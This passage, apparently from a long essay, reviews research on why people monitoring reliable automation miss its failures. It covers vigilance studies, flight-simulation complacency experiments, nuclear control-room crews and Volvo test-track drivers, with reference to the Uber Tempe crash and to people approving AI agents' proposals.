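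Some evidence suggests that low arousal matters. Mackworth found in 1950 that amphetamine reduced the vigilance decrement, but heart rate and skin conductance, the traditional signs of arousal, do not reliably rise and fall with performance. A related idea is that the watcher's mind wanders. French researchers quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, think mind wandering may be closely connected with the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people lose track of what an automated system is doing and struggle to take over, but they add that nobody has yet demonstrated the exact causal link.

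These accounts make opposite predictions about a harder watching task. If detection falls because the watcher runs out of resources, it should fall more steeply when signals are fainter or events are faster. If it falls because the watcher is bored, a somewhat harder task should keep her alert for longer. Warm and colleagues' view is more convincing for typical laboratory tasks, because people find those tasks demanding and stressful, which they should not if they are merely understimulated. The two views are partly compatible, since it may take effort to keep one's mind on something dull. Helton and Russell mention researchers who have looked for such a compromise.

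Resource theory is probably more relevant to reviewing software than to sitting in a test car. A person approving an agent's proposals makes one decision after another, much like a participant in a vigilance experiment. A test driver on a familiar loop, in a car that drives well, may have little to decide for long stretches, so boredom is a more plausible explanation there. Few experiments have been as long or as uneventful as an operator's ordinary week.

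*The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary that draws on psychology and neuroscience and presents no new data, argues that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. This is easier to accept than Bainbridge's claim about monitoring, since everyone has lapses, but it is less useful. A developer needs to know how often lapses happen, how long they last and whether they become more common as the system improves.

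### Attention that moves elsewhere

A supervisor can remain alert and still fail to watch the system because she is attending to something else. This is the main idea in the model Parasuraman and Manzey propose in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They attribute both complacency and automation bias to the interaction of characteristics of the person, the situation and the automated system.

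In the model, a supervisor with several tasks shifts her attention away from the automated one when it seems to be going well and toward those that need her. She may look at its display less often, or look without taking in what it shows. Usually nothing goes wrong, and she gets more of her other work done. This makes her more willing to neglect the system again, so her neglect can deepen even if the system's reliability stays the same. Noticing a failure makes her less willing to neglect it, but a reliable system's failures are mostly far apart, so she tends to check less over time.

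Such a loop can develop without automation. Aerossurance describes a near miss in May 2015 near Doncaster, when a team of railway workers walked back from their work site while trains were running. They had done the same thing once earlier that day without incident, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. All of them agreed that complacency had played a part.

The attention-allocation model predicts that complacency will largely disappear when the supervisor has nothing else to do. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same automated system and only one group a second task. If both groups missed equally many failures, that would be evidence against the model. Researchers would need to decide what counts as a competing task before seeing the results, because if they could count daydreaming, almost any lapse would fit the model.

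*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) shows that a fairly simple learning process could produce several of these effects. The connectionist model, a network of simple units whose connections change with experience, reproduced the basic finding that people monitor reliable automation poorly. It also reproduced the effects of varying the automation's reliability, making the task more complex, and returning control to the operator from time to time. Learning of this kind is enough to explain the laboratory findings, but people could produce the same results in a different way.

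### What trust adds

Supervisors may stop checking because they come to trust the system. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested this in two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As the automation became more reliable, participants trusted it more and monitored it less well. They also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system, and when the displays were more mentally demanding.

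This pattern is consistent with reliability creating trust, which then reduces monitoring. But it would also appear if reliability increased trust and reduced monitoring separately. A participant who rarely needs to act on the displays may get into the habit of looking at them less and, when asked, also say that she trusts them.

To show that trust explains the fall in attention, researchers would have to find that, among people using equally reliable systems, those who trust more monitor less. In practice, stated trust is only weakly linked to how closely people monitor. A supervisor who says she is wary may still miss a failure because she was busy. Part of the weakness may come from the way researchers measure trust and monitoring. Bailey and Scerbo tested whether operators could detect a single automation failure over three sessions, but one catch or miss is weak evidence of how an operator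 usually monitors. A questionnaire at the end of a session is also a crude measure of what she believed when she decided not to look.

Asking supervisors whether they trust the system too much would therefore be a poor way to find the inattentive ones. Tracking where they look, or how long they spend on each approval, would measure their attention more directly.

### When checking seldom is the right choice

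Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that checking less can be the right choice, whereas the explanations so far treat it as a failing. A person monitoring several things cannot watch them all continuously, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention in the best possible way. A missed failure is therefore not enough to show complacency. Researchers must work out how often she should have checked and show that she checked less often. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when the fault may lie in the design of the system.

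A small example shows the reasoning. Suppose that an administrator whose time costs $60 an hour needs five minutes to check whether an agent is right to restart an application. Each check costs $5. If he lets a wrong restart through, it causes $2,000 of damage that a check would have prevented. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the proposal is wrong, L is the avoidable loss and c is the cost of the check. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, approving without a check loses $20 on average, so he should check. If one in 1,000 is wrong, he loses only $2 on average and the check is a waste of money. The two sides balance at one wrong proposal in 400. If his checks catch only half of the wrong restarts, the avoidable loss halves, and checking stops being worthwhile at one in 200. An administrator who stops reading the proposals of a very reliable agent may therefore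 be behaving sensibly.

The same calculation gives a different answer in a test car. Suppose the car travels at 25 miles an hour, makes an error that needs an intervention once every 10,000 miles, and kills someone in one of every 100 cases where the operator fails to intervene. If we value a life at $10 million, an hour without a watchful operator costs $250 in expected deaths alone (25/10,000 × 1/100 × $10 million). That is several times what the operator is likely to earn in an hour, so she ought to watch the whole time, even though she would wait an average of 400 hours between errors. These figures are invented, but they show that whether watching is worthwhile depends on the stakes as well as the failure rate.

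They also show why operators and employers might disagree about what is rational. The operator has to endure the tedium of watching, but most of the risk falls on pedestrians. If the operator considers mainly her own tedium and the small chance that anyone will review the camera footage, she may watch much less than she would if she considered everyone's losses.

During a supervised stage, nobody yet knows p. After 100 correct proposals in a row, the administrator may feel that the agent is safe, but an agent that was wrong 3 per cent of the time would still produce such a run about once in 20 attempts. At that error rate, each unchecked approval would lose $60 on average, so he should still be checking. Each check also gives him evidence about the agent's error rate, which will help him decide whether to let it act alone. The simple formula leaves out this benefit, so it underestimates how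 much checking is worthwhile during the stage.

The rational account also makes testable predictions. People should check more when a failure would have worse consequences, when a check takes less time or effort, or when the system has recently failed. Once they have a good estimate of the failure rate, they should check at a steady rate. Rational sampling would not explain their behaviour if they kept checking less and less while the system's reliability and the stakes stayed the same, or if they ignored a large rise in the stakes.

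Researchers do not agree on the best rate of checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model of a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among them. In this model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. In the restart example, however, less checking is better as the agent improves, so the best rate apparently depends on the penalties the modeller assigns to checks and misses.

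According to the sampling model, people in earlier experiments who used constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they should have, but became more efficient over time. The paper treats this improvement as inconsistent with the conclusion that they were complacent. This need not contradict the decline with experience that Bailey and Scerbo found, since a supervisor can divide her attention more efficiently and still miss more failures. But two researchers could look at similar behaviour and disagree about whether it was getting worse.

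The benchmark was less of a problem in Tempe, because Vasquez's long glances at the console meant she was monitoring too little by almost any reasonable standard.

### The dispute over the concept

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use automation-induced complacency as their leading example of a folk model, a common-sense idea that experts have adopted without giving it scientific content. They object that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also say that people easily extend it to situations it was never meant to cover, and that nothing could prove it false, which is close to Green's complaint about circular explanation.

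Accident reports give some support to the criticism that the term "complacency" is applied too broadly. The cases collected by Aerossurance include a police helicopter pilot who passed up chances to land in worsening conditions, a pilot who miscalculated an airliner's take-off performance, and an army organisation's approach to parachuting safety. These have little in common with monitoring an automated system. British rail investigators reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 and classified 75 per cent of them under "complacency and over familiarity", the most common classification. Aerossurance warns that the investigators may have been using the word as a convenient label.

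Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 to this paper and to an earlier one by Dekker and Woods. They defended three concepts: situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload, and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support all three, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and that all three are distinct from performance. Because researchers can measure them separately from performance, they can also find them absent, so claims about them can be shown to be false. The three researchers also accused the critics of factual and conceptual errors in describing their framework for designing automated systems.

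The reply works for workload, because a person can do a task perfectly and still report that it was exhausting. It works less well for complacency, which was not one of the three concepts. Measuring trust does not help defend the concept of complacency either, because people's stated trust only weakly predicts how they monitor. A better defence is to define complacency as inadequate monitoring, as the NTSB does, and to set the standard for adequate monitoring in advance.

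This defence accepts much of the criticism. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted their field to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance, which gaze records describe. The defence also makes complacency a description of behaviour that still needs explaining. Vasquez did monitor too little, but the cause could have been habit, boredom, a competing interest or a belief that the car would cope. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance discusses, suggested that investigators should ask instead how people perceived a risk and how much of it they were willing to tolerate. Those questions help distinguish an operator who lacks information, because they do not realise that the car can fail, from one who knows and looks away anyway, accepting a risk on someone else's behalf.

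### Minutes and months

The explanations also cover different periods. Depleted resources and boredom explain a decline within one watch. Shifting attention, trust and rational sampling depend on what the supervisor has learned about the system, so they can explain a decline over months. A change in criterion can happen over either period, because she may adjust to rare failures during her first afternoon and keep adjusting as weeks pass without one.

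The table sets out what each explanation leads us to expect after three changes that an experimenter could make.

| Explanation | After a night's rest | After the supervisor notices a failure | With no competing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher criterion | Little change, if she still expects few failures | She reacts to weaker evidence | Little change |
| Depleted resources | Detection recovers | Little change | Slower decline |
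| Boredom | Detection recovers, then falls again | Brief recovery | Faster decline |
| Attention moving to other tasks | Little change | She checks more, until the record is clean again | Most of the problem disappears |
| Rational sampling | No change | She checks more, because she now thinks failures are likelier | She checks more, because looking costs her less |

The explanations differ least in what they predict after a supervisor notices a failure, so we learn little about why she had been careless if she then becomes more careful. The effects of rest and competing tasks are better tests of the explanations. If people who have slept well start each day checking less than they did a month earlier, tiredness cannot be the main reason for the decline.

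Several of these mechanisms probably operate in the same person, and one can set off another. A tired supervisor may miss an error late in the day. If it causes no obvious harm, she remembers that day as another without mistakes, and starts the next day rested but with less reason to check.

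## Laboratory experiments on monitoring reliable automation

In a laboratory, experimenters can vary how often a system fails, how visible its failures are or what else the participant has to do, while holding the other two constant. This was not possible with Uber's operators. Most experiments on automation complacency use a simple flight simulation on a computer screen. They grew out of older research on people who watched for rare signals without automation.

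### Rare signals

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before he began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face in small jumps, one a second. Participants pressed a key whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times in each half-hour, or about once in 150 jumps. Mackworth reported in 1948 that people missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the last. The decline was moderate, and most of it came early. Researchers have since found similar declines in people who watch for computer intrusions, run semi-automated trains or control industrial processes.

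Rarity also causes misses when people examine items one at a time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, showed volunteers pictures crowded with overlapping objects and asked whether each one contained a tool. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. This increase in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. In later experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues found that people also gave fewer false alarms when tools were rare, as a higher criterion would produce.

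Some of the extra misses may come from pressing the wrong key. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that participants had pressed the "absent" key out of habit and noticed a moment too late. Two years later, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that the extra misses persisted in a search resembling baggage screening, even when people could correct their answers. For someone approving an agent's proposals, an "undo" button would help if they pressed too quickly but not if they never saw the error.

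### The 1993 flight simulation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), unlike Mackworth and Wolfe, gave participants a machine that did most of the detecting for them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, they presented their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

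For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 88 per cent or a little over half. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with a constant routine caught 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a changing routine caught 82 per cent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

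When the researchers removed the flying and fuel tasks, so that participants only had to watch for malfunctions, participants caught nearly all of the automated routine's failures, however reliable it was. The contrast with the three-task condition is the best laboratory evidence that complacency comes from attention moving to other tasks. The malfunctions were easy enough to see, since people with nothing else to do saw them. Boredom is a poor explanation because it should have hurt participants with one task more than those with three.

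The benefit of changing reliability is harder to interpret. The number of failures cannot explain it, because the changing routine was on average more reliable than the constant low one and less reliable than the constant high one. Participants may never have settled on how much monitoring the routine needed. Software under test also changes, sometimes every week, and operators who know that an update may have made it worse could stay warier than people using a finished product. The experiment does not establish this, because its routine moved between two very different levels of reliability, whereas operators would not notice an update that took a car from one error in 8,000 miles to one in 10,000.

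The difference between constant high and constant low reliability was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that monitoring gets worse as automation gets better, although people often cite it as proof. The groups were small enough to have hidden a real difference. Other experiments did find an effect of reliability. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even with poor automation they caught fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) also found an effect of reliability. In an experiment with 120 non-pilots, Singh, Tiwari and Singh varied both the reliability of the automation and the length of training with it, and again found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. Participants also reported a lower mental workload at the end than at the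 start, which fits with their having checked less.

Participants might have missed failures because the automated display sat at the edge of the screen, away from the flying task. The same laboratory tested this by moving the display to the centre. Six people worked with a routine whose reliability stayed at 87.5 per cent, and six with one whose reliability alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 per cent. Monitoring was again poor only with the constant routine. There was also no sign that participants did better on one task at the expense of another. This does not fit well with the attention-allocation model, in which a person neglects the automated task to do better at the rest. Twelve people are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a person can have the display directly in front of them and still not take it in.

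### One failure, or a very reliable system

All of these routines failed often. A reliability of 56.25 per cent over a ten-minute block is possible only if the block contains at least 16 malfunctions, so the routine with 87.5 per cent reliability must have missed at least two every ten minutes. No developer would ask a supervisor to test whether a system that fails this often could act alone.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants with other tasks to do were less likely to notice the failure than those who only monitored the automation. Those with several tasks also showed a vigilance decrement, missing the failure more often when it came near the end of the session than near the beginning.

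Bailey and Scerbo came closer to realistic conditions, using automation that was much more reliable than the 1993 routine and failed only once over three sessions. They found that monitoring got worse as reliability and experience increased. Bailey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), appears to describe the same two studies. In it, Bailey adds that monitoring of the harder displays kept getting worse as participants gained experience. Participants who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, also monitored less well overall.

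These are the laboratory results closest to the situation of an operator whose car has driven well for months. A decline from one session to the next cannot be due only to tiredness within a session, because participants start each one afresh. Three sessions give them only a short history with the automation, though, and by the third they may also have lost interest in the experiment, regardless of what they have learned about the automation.

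An experiment that shows each person only one failure needs many people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a group that catches 75 per cent of failures and one that catches 50 per cent, it needs nearly 60 people in each group. Most experiments in this field are smaller, so they can miss large differences.

The evidence on the first failure is mixed. Merlo and colleagues (2000) found that people often missed an automated aid's first failure and did better at catching later ones. An early failure during a supervised stage might therefore make an operator more careful. But participants in the 1993 experiment encountered repeated failures over two hours and still missed two out of three when the routine was constant. A failure may make people more careful only if they notice it.

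How the automation fails also matters. In a simulation of process control, participants diagnosed faults with an aid that was right several times in a row and then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Participants whose aid disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Those given a wrong diagnosis became much less accurate, because many accepted it. Participants could see when the aid was missing and knew they had to diagnose the fault themselves, but the wrong diagnosis was a silent failure that looked exactly like a correct one.

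### Pilots, controllers and individual differences

Most participants were students, who might be worse at monitoring than people who do it for a living. The few experiments with professionals suggest that experience does not remove the problem. In 2001, Galster and Parasuraman found that private pilots qualified to fly on instruments caught fewer engine malfunctions with an automatic monitoring system than when they watched the engines themselves.

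Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an experiment by Victor Riley on when people rely on automation. Participants had to decide whether a character was a letter or a number while holding a marker on a target, and they could hand the first task to an automatic system that was right either 50 or 90 per cent of the time. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the students used it, depending on the workload, and the proportion did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. Riley measured whether people chose to use a system, not how closely they watched it. Still, a test operator who keeps a car in autonomous mode while it is misbehaving is making the same choice as those pilots.

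The results for air traffic controllers were less clear. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) had 20 experienced controllers look for aircraft on course to come too close to each other, with and without an automatic aid. The aid helped when it worked. When it was unreliable, the controllers tended to do worse than they did without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). They used the unreliable aid last, after practising the task, so the comparison probably understates the harm.

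Pilots' reports suggest that competing tasks also interfere with monitoring outside the laboratory. Jones and Endsley (1996) examined 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of mishaps from American pilots and controllers. Failure to monitor was the largest source of errors in awareness, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Pilots may find it easier to admit to being busy than to trusting the autopilot too much, so the reports may not reliably show how common each cause is.

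Some people monitor automation worse than others. Gawron describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues (2001) in which 40 students completed three questionnaires and then worked on the three-part flight simulation for two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Students who scored above the median on "complacency potential", a scale based on attitudes to things like cash machines, caught fewer of the automation's failures. They also did worse at steering, which did not involve trusting automation. Their scores correlated strongly with a measure of everyday lapses such as not noticing signposts (r = 0.71) and with proneness to boredom (r = 0.60). The scale may therefore measure how easily someone loses concentration rather than a specific tendency to trust automation too much. That distinction might not matter to a company choosing test operators, but a median split of 40 students is weak evidence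 for rejecting applicants.

### The null result of 1989

Before the 1993 experiment, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) looked for complacency in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* and mostly failed to find it. They worked at the medical institute of the Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning to give controllers automatic warnings of conflicts between aircraft. They expected people with such an aid to come to depend on it and stop searching.

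Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and a small block of text beside each aircraft gave its altitude and speed. Participants had 90 seconds to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant continually comparing numbers. They also had to notice when three Xs replaced an altitude, which was much easier. Half of the students had an aid that announced the matching pairs. It missed two of the 24 pairs, one in the first half-hour and one near the end, so it was about 92 per cent reliable. The researchers told these students that the aid would miss a few and that they were its backup.

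| Conflicts that the aid missed | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| First half-hour: caught by | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| First half-hour: average time to catch | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| End of session: caught by | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| End of session: average time to catch | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The two groups caught almost the same number. Students with the aid were significantly slower only at its first miss, contrary to the researchers' prediction that dependence would grow. Tiredness and boredom increased equally in both groups.

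The null result is weak because each group had only 20 people. The end-of-session figures are compatible with the aid lowering detection by 30 percentage points, and also with the aid raising it by 20. When the aid first missed a conflict, students using it took 14 seconds longer to notice. That delay is more serious than it looks, because the 90-second limit gave the students ample time to recover, while an operator in Tempe had between 2 and 4 seconds.

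The design may also have protected the students from complacency. They had to find the Xs without help, and the Xs appeared where the altitudes did, so this task kept bringing their eyes back to the numbers they needed. In the 1993 simulation, the other tasks drew people's eyes away from the automated one. Thackray and Touchstone suggested another reason, that students who knew they were the backup took the role seriously. They thought complacency might not be a serious problem in short periods of monitoring, but warned that their findings could not show what happens with systems that almost never fail. They thought answering that would require long field studies in which researchers introduced rare failures into realistic work.

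In the same experiment, students working without an aid took 19.8 seconds on average to find two aircraft at the same altitude during the first hour and 30.4 seconds during the second. They noticed the Xs as quickly at the end as at the beginning. The long watch thus slowed their detection of problems they had to work out, but not of problems they could simply see. A reviewer looking for a wrong assumption in an agent's plan probably faces the first kind of problem, and a driver watching for a stopped lorry may face the second.

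### Crews in a nuclear control room

The most serious challenge to the laboratory findings comes from nuclear power. It concerns the degree of automation, or how much of the work a system takes over, from displaying information to carrying out actions. Degree differs from reliability, but a system on probation to act alone has a high degree of automation almost by definition.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) meta-analyzed 18 studies. A higher degree of automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people using more highly automated systems performed worse and understood the situation less well. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The studies included very little work by professionals in realistic settings.

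Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Jamieson had found an effect of reliability on a screen-based task in 2004, so he was not opposed to the idea of complacency. The crews worked through realistic procedures with different amounts of computer help, including none. More automation did not make them worse at handling a failure or reduce their workload, but their awareness of the situation went up. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

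Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested their model. Their main objection was that a valve in the plant failed but the computer guiding the crews never did, and a working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. A fair test would have had the computer recommend a wrong step or leave out something critical. They also objected that the experiment measured awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, not what the readings were at the time. The crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, as the model predicts.

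The objection about the valve is strong for a supervised stage, where the question is whether people catch the system's own mistakes. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in 2024 that the objection defines automation failure too narrowly, because automation depends on underlying sensors and equipment and often fails because of them. That is true of many aircraft accidents, but less true of their experiment, in which nothing misled the computer into giving bad advice.

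The study was also small, with eight crews each taking part in four scenarios. Every scenario contained a valve that stayed open, so after the first, the crews had good reason to look for another. They also had no competing task, and laboratory participants without one had monitored almost perfectly. The result, even if correct, therefore does not contradict the 1993 experiment.

Critics of the lumberjack effect have cited other small studies whose results lean in its favour. In a 2009 study by Calhoun and colleagues, six people routing simulated drones reacted more slowly with more automation when it was unreliable (p = 0.16). Cummings and Mitchell found in 2007 that people supervising several drones did worse under the highest degree of automation (three participants in each condition, p = 0.07). Together with the controllers' result, these look more like a real effect that the samples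 were too small to confirm than like no effect. Wickens and colleagues, who have a stake in the model, claim only that its application to real work remains an open question, and the evidence from professionals supports that.

### From the screen to a supervised stage

These experiments differ from a real supervised stage most in their failure rates. Thackray and Touchstone's aid failed once an hour. A car that failed that often would do so about 2,000 times over California's 50,000 test miles, and nobody would consider removing its safety driver. If a car errs only once in 400 hours, an experimenter would have to pay for about 24,000 hours of watching to give 60 people one error each, and for as many again to run a comparison group. That is why no laboratory has tested people at realistic failure rates. The trend from May and colleagues through Bailey and Scerbo suggests that catch rates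 would be lower still, but nobody knows how much lower, so the 33 per cent from 1993 cannot serve as an estimate for a test car.

The automation in laboratory experiments usually fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Real systems tend to fail in particular circumstances. An operator who has seen a car hesitate at roadworks can pay more attention when she sees cones, even if she relaxes elsewhere. Bagheri and Jamieson found that complacency was worse when participants had no explanation of the aid's behaviour, which suggests that people can use such knowledge. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how well experienced operators monitor. Such knowledge would not help with failures in unfamiliar circumstances, which are the most important ones to find during a supervised stage.

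It is not obvious whether people pay more attention in the laboratory or when supervising a real system. Missing a failure in an experiment has no consequences for the participant, while a driver who misses one could kill a pedestrian and might therefore watch more closely. But the participant has an experimenter nearby, knows that the session will soon end and has good reason to suspect that something will go wrong in it. Thackray and Touchstone watched their participants on closed-circuit television throughout, whereas Uber's managers rarely looked at recordings of their drivers. Vasquez probably watched the road less than any of the students watched their gauges.

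The near-perfect record of participants who only had to watch is the hardest result to apply outside the laboratory. It seems to support giving an operator no other duties, as Uber did when it resumed road testing with a second person to log events. But it also seems to conflict with the decline Mackworth found and with Bainbridge's claim that nobody can keep watching for unlikely events. Different conditions could explain this apparent conflict. The 1993 participants watched for half an hour at a time, and faults were frequent enough to reward regular checks of the gauges. Mackworth's participants watched for two hours, and each double jump lasted only a moment. A test driver's shift is longer than either, and the events she watches for may not happen all month.

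Participants in the experiment who had one task could do nothing else. An operator left alone for hours with an uneventful job can find a second task, such as using a phone, which is more interesting than watching the road. An employer who takes away the tablet removes one competing task but leaves the operator more time to look for another.

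## Simulator and test-track experiments with drivers

In the flight simulations, participants with nothing else to do caught nearly every failure, but they only had to report them. A driver who supervises a car must see the hazard, judge whether the car will deal with it and, if not, take over at speed. Researchers can study these steps in driving simulators and on closed test tracks, where they choose the moment of failure and can keep everyone safe.

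### A simulated motorway

De Waard and colleagues (1999) had 20 people drive a normal car in a simulator and ride on an automated highway, where cars drive themselves and can travel close together in a line. Participants followed the car ahead at a gap of 1 second or 0.25 seconds, or led the line. In an emergency condition, the system failed and drivers had to take over speed control to keep the gap from shrinking to 10 centimetres. Only half did so.

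With 20 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Participants were less activated and made less mental effort when the car drove itself, which fits the boredom explanation. But they rated the emergency as the riskiest condition, so some of those who did nothing may well have recognised the danger, at least afterwards. De Waard and colleagues concluded that a system that needs drivers to step in should not give them a passive role, and that its failures should be easy to notice.

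### Thirty minutes on a test track

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees in a real Volvo XC90, the same model as Uber's. None of the participants developed driving automation or worked as test drivers. Each supervised the car for 30 minutes on a track in Sweden while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly. A safety driver sat in the back. Then the car ahead swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, which left the participant about three seconds to react. The NTSB thought an attentive operator in Tempe would have had 2 to 4 seconds.

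In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. They banned phones and gave no reminders to pay attention. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at a time. One participant looked at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds, longer than Vasquez's longest glance, despite having no television show to watch. Another was asleep when the object appeared. Nobody crashed, because in this experiment the car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the object. Only one person had started to steer by then, but the others might still have avoided the object if the car had not braked.

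In the next two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned the driver. The researchers also tried to prepare participants better. One group of 16 read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their duty to supervise. The other 60 had half an hour of classroom training, which included an example where the car failed to detect an obstacle and the driver had to brake or steer. Everyone received a warning if they looked away for too long, and half of the trained participants also received one if they took their hands off the wheel.

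| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom | Eyes on the road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom | Eyes on the road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object, and the groups did not differ significantly. Sixteen of the 21 had learned in training, usually within the previous two weeks, that the car might not detect an obstacle.

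Cars on sale had the same weakness. The BBC's *Are drivers misled by semi-automated cars?* describes a demonstration by Thatcham Research in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, followed another car up to standing traffic and stopped behind it. On the next run, the car in front changed lanes at the last moment, and the Tesla hit a stationary dummy car. A driver who had seen only the first run could reasonably have thought that the car stops for stationary vehicles.

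### Eyes on the road, waiting for the car

The reminders made participants look at the road more, as the researchers intended. Between 10 and 15 seconds before reaching the object, those who received them had their eyes on the road 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment. All five people who hit the bag after reading the manual were looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. None of them had their hands on the wheel, while all 11 who avoided the bag had taken hold of it.

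The third experiment gives no evidence that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel prevents crashes. Nine of the 30 people who had to do so hit the object, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. The groups were small, so the rule could have lowered the crash rate by about 15 percentage points or raised it by nearly 30. Seven of the nine who hit the object under the rule had their hands on the wheel, so holding it did not guarantee that a driver would turn it.

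Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the videos of these 76 drivers and timed each step of their reactions. They grouped the drivers by how much each driver reported, after the event, having trusted the car to handle it.

| Median time before reaching the object | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
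| First sign of surprise | 7.6 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Starts to steer | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, several seconds before the car ahead swerved, because the object had been briefly visible on a bend. The high-trust drivers steered 0.8 seconds later than the other group, and their cars travelled about 16 metres in that time. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

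According to interviews, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act. Most had seen something and were waiting for the car to deal with it. One was about to steer but thought the car would go round the bag by itself.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay through looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer. A driver steering by hand brakes when the image grows faster than she expects. If she expects the car to brake, she accepts more looming before deciding that something is wrong. They cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) in which the car in front braked and the driver's adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe distance, failed without warning. These drivers braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who knew that their car would only hold a set speed and never brake for them.

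A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has little time left to act. When the car ahead swerved on the test track, the object was about 60 metres away. A car at 70 km/h can stop in a little over 20 metres on a dry road, so a driver had nearly two seconds to start braking fully. In the first experiment, when the car did handle the obstacle, it began to brake about one second after the object came into view. Until then, drivers could not tell from the car's behaviour whether it would stop. A driver who waited that long had less than a second left to notice that the car was not braking and press the pedal. Most drivers steered instead, which they could probably start slightly later.

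A test operator has even more reason to wait, because her employer learns less about how the car handles obstacles if she takes over each time one appears. She can pay full attention to the road and still intervene too late because she is giving the car a chance to respond.

Most of these drivers were monitoring well when the object appeared, judging by gaze, the usual measure, and a gaze-tracking camera would have detected little wrong with many of them in the last few seconds. Their crashes therefore do not fit neatly under complacency defined as inadequate monitoring. They are closer to automation bias, specifically errors of omission.

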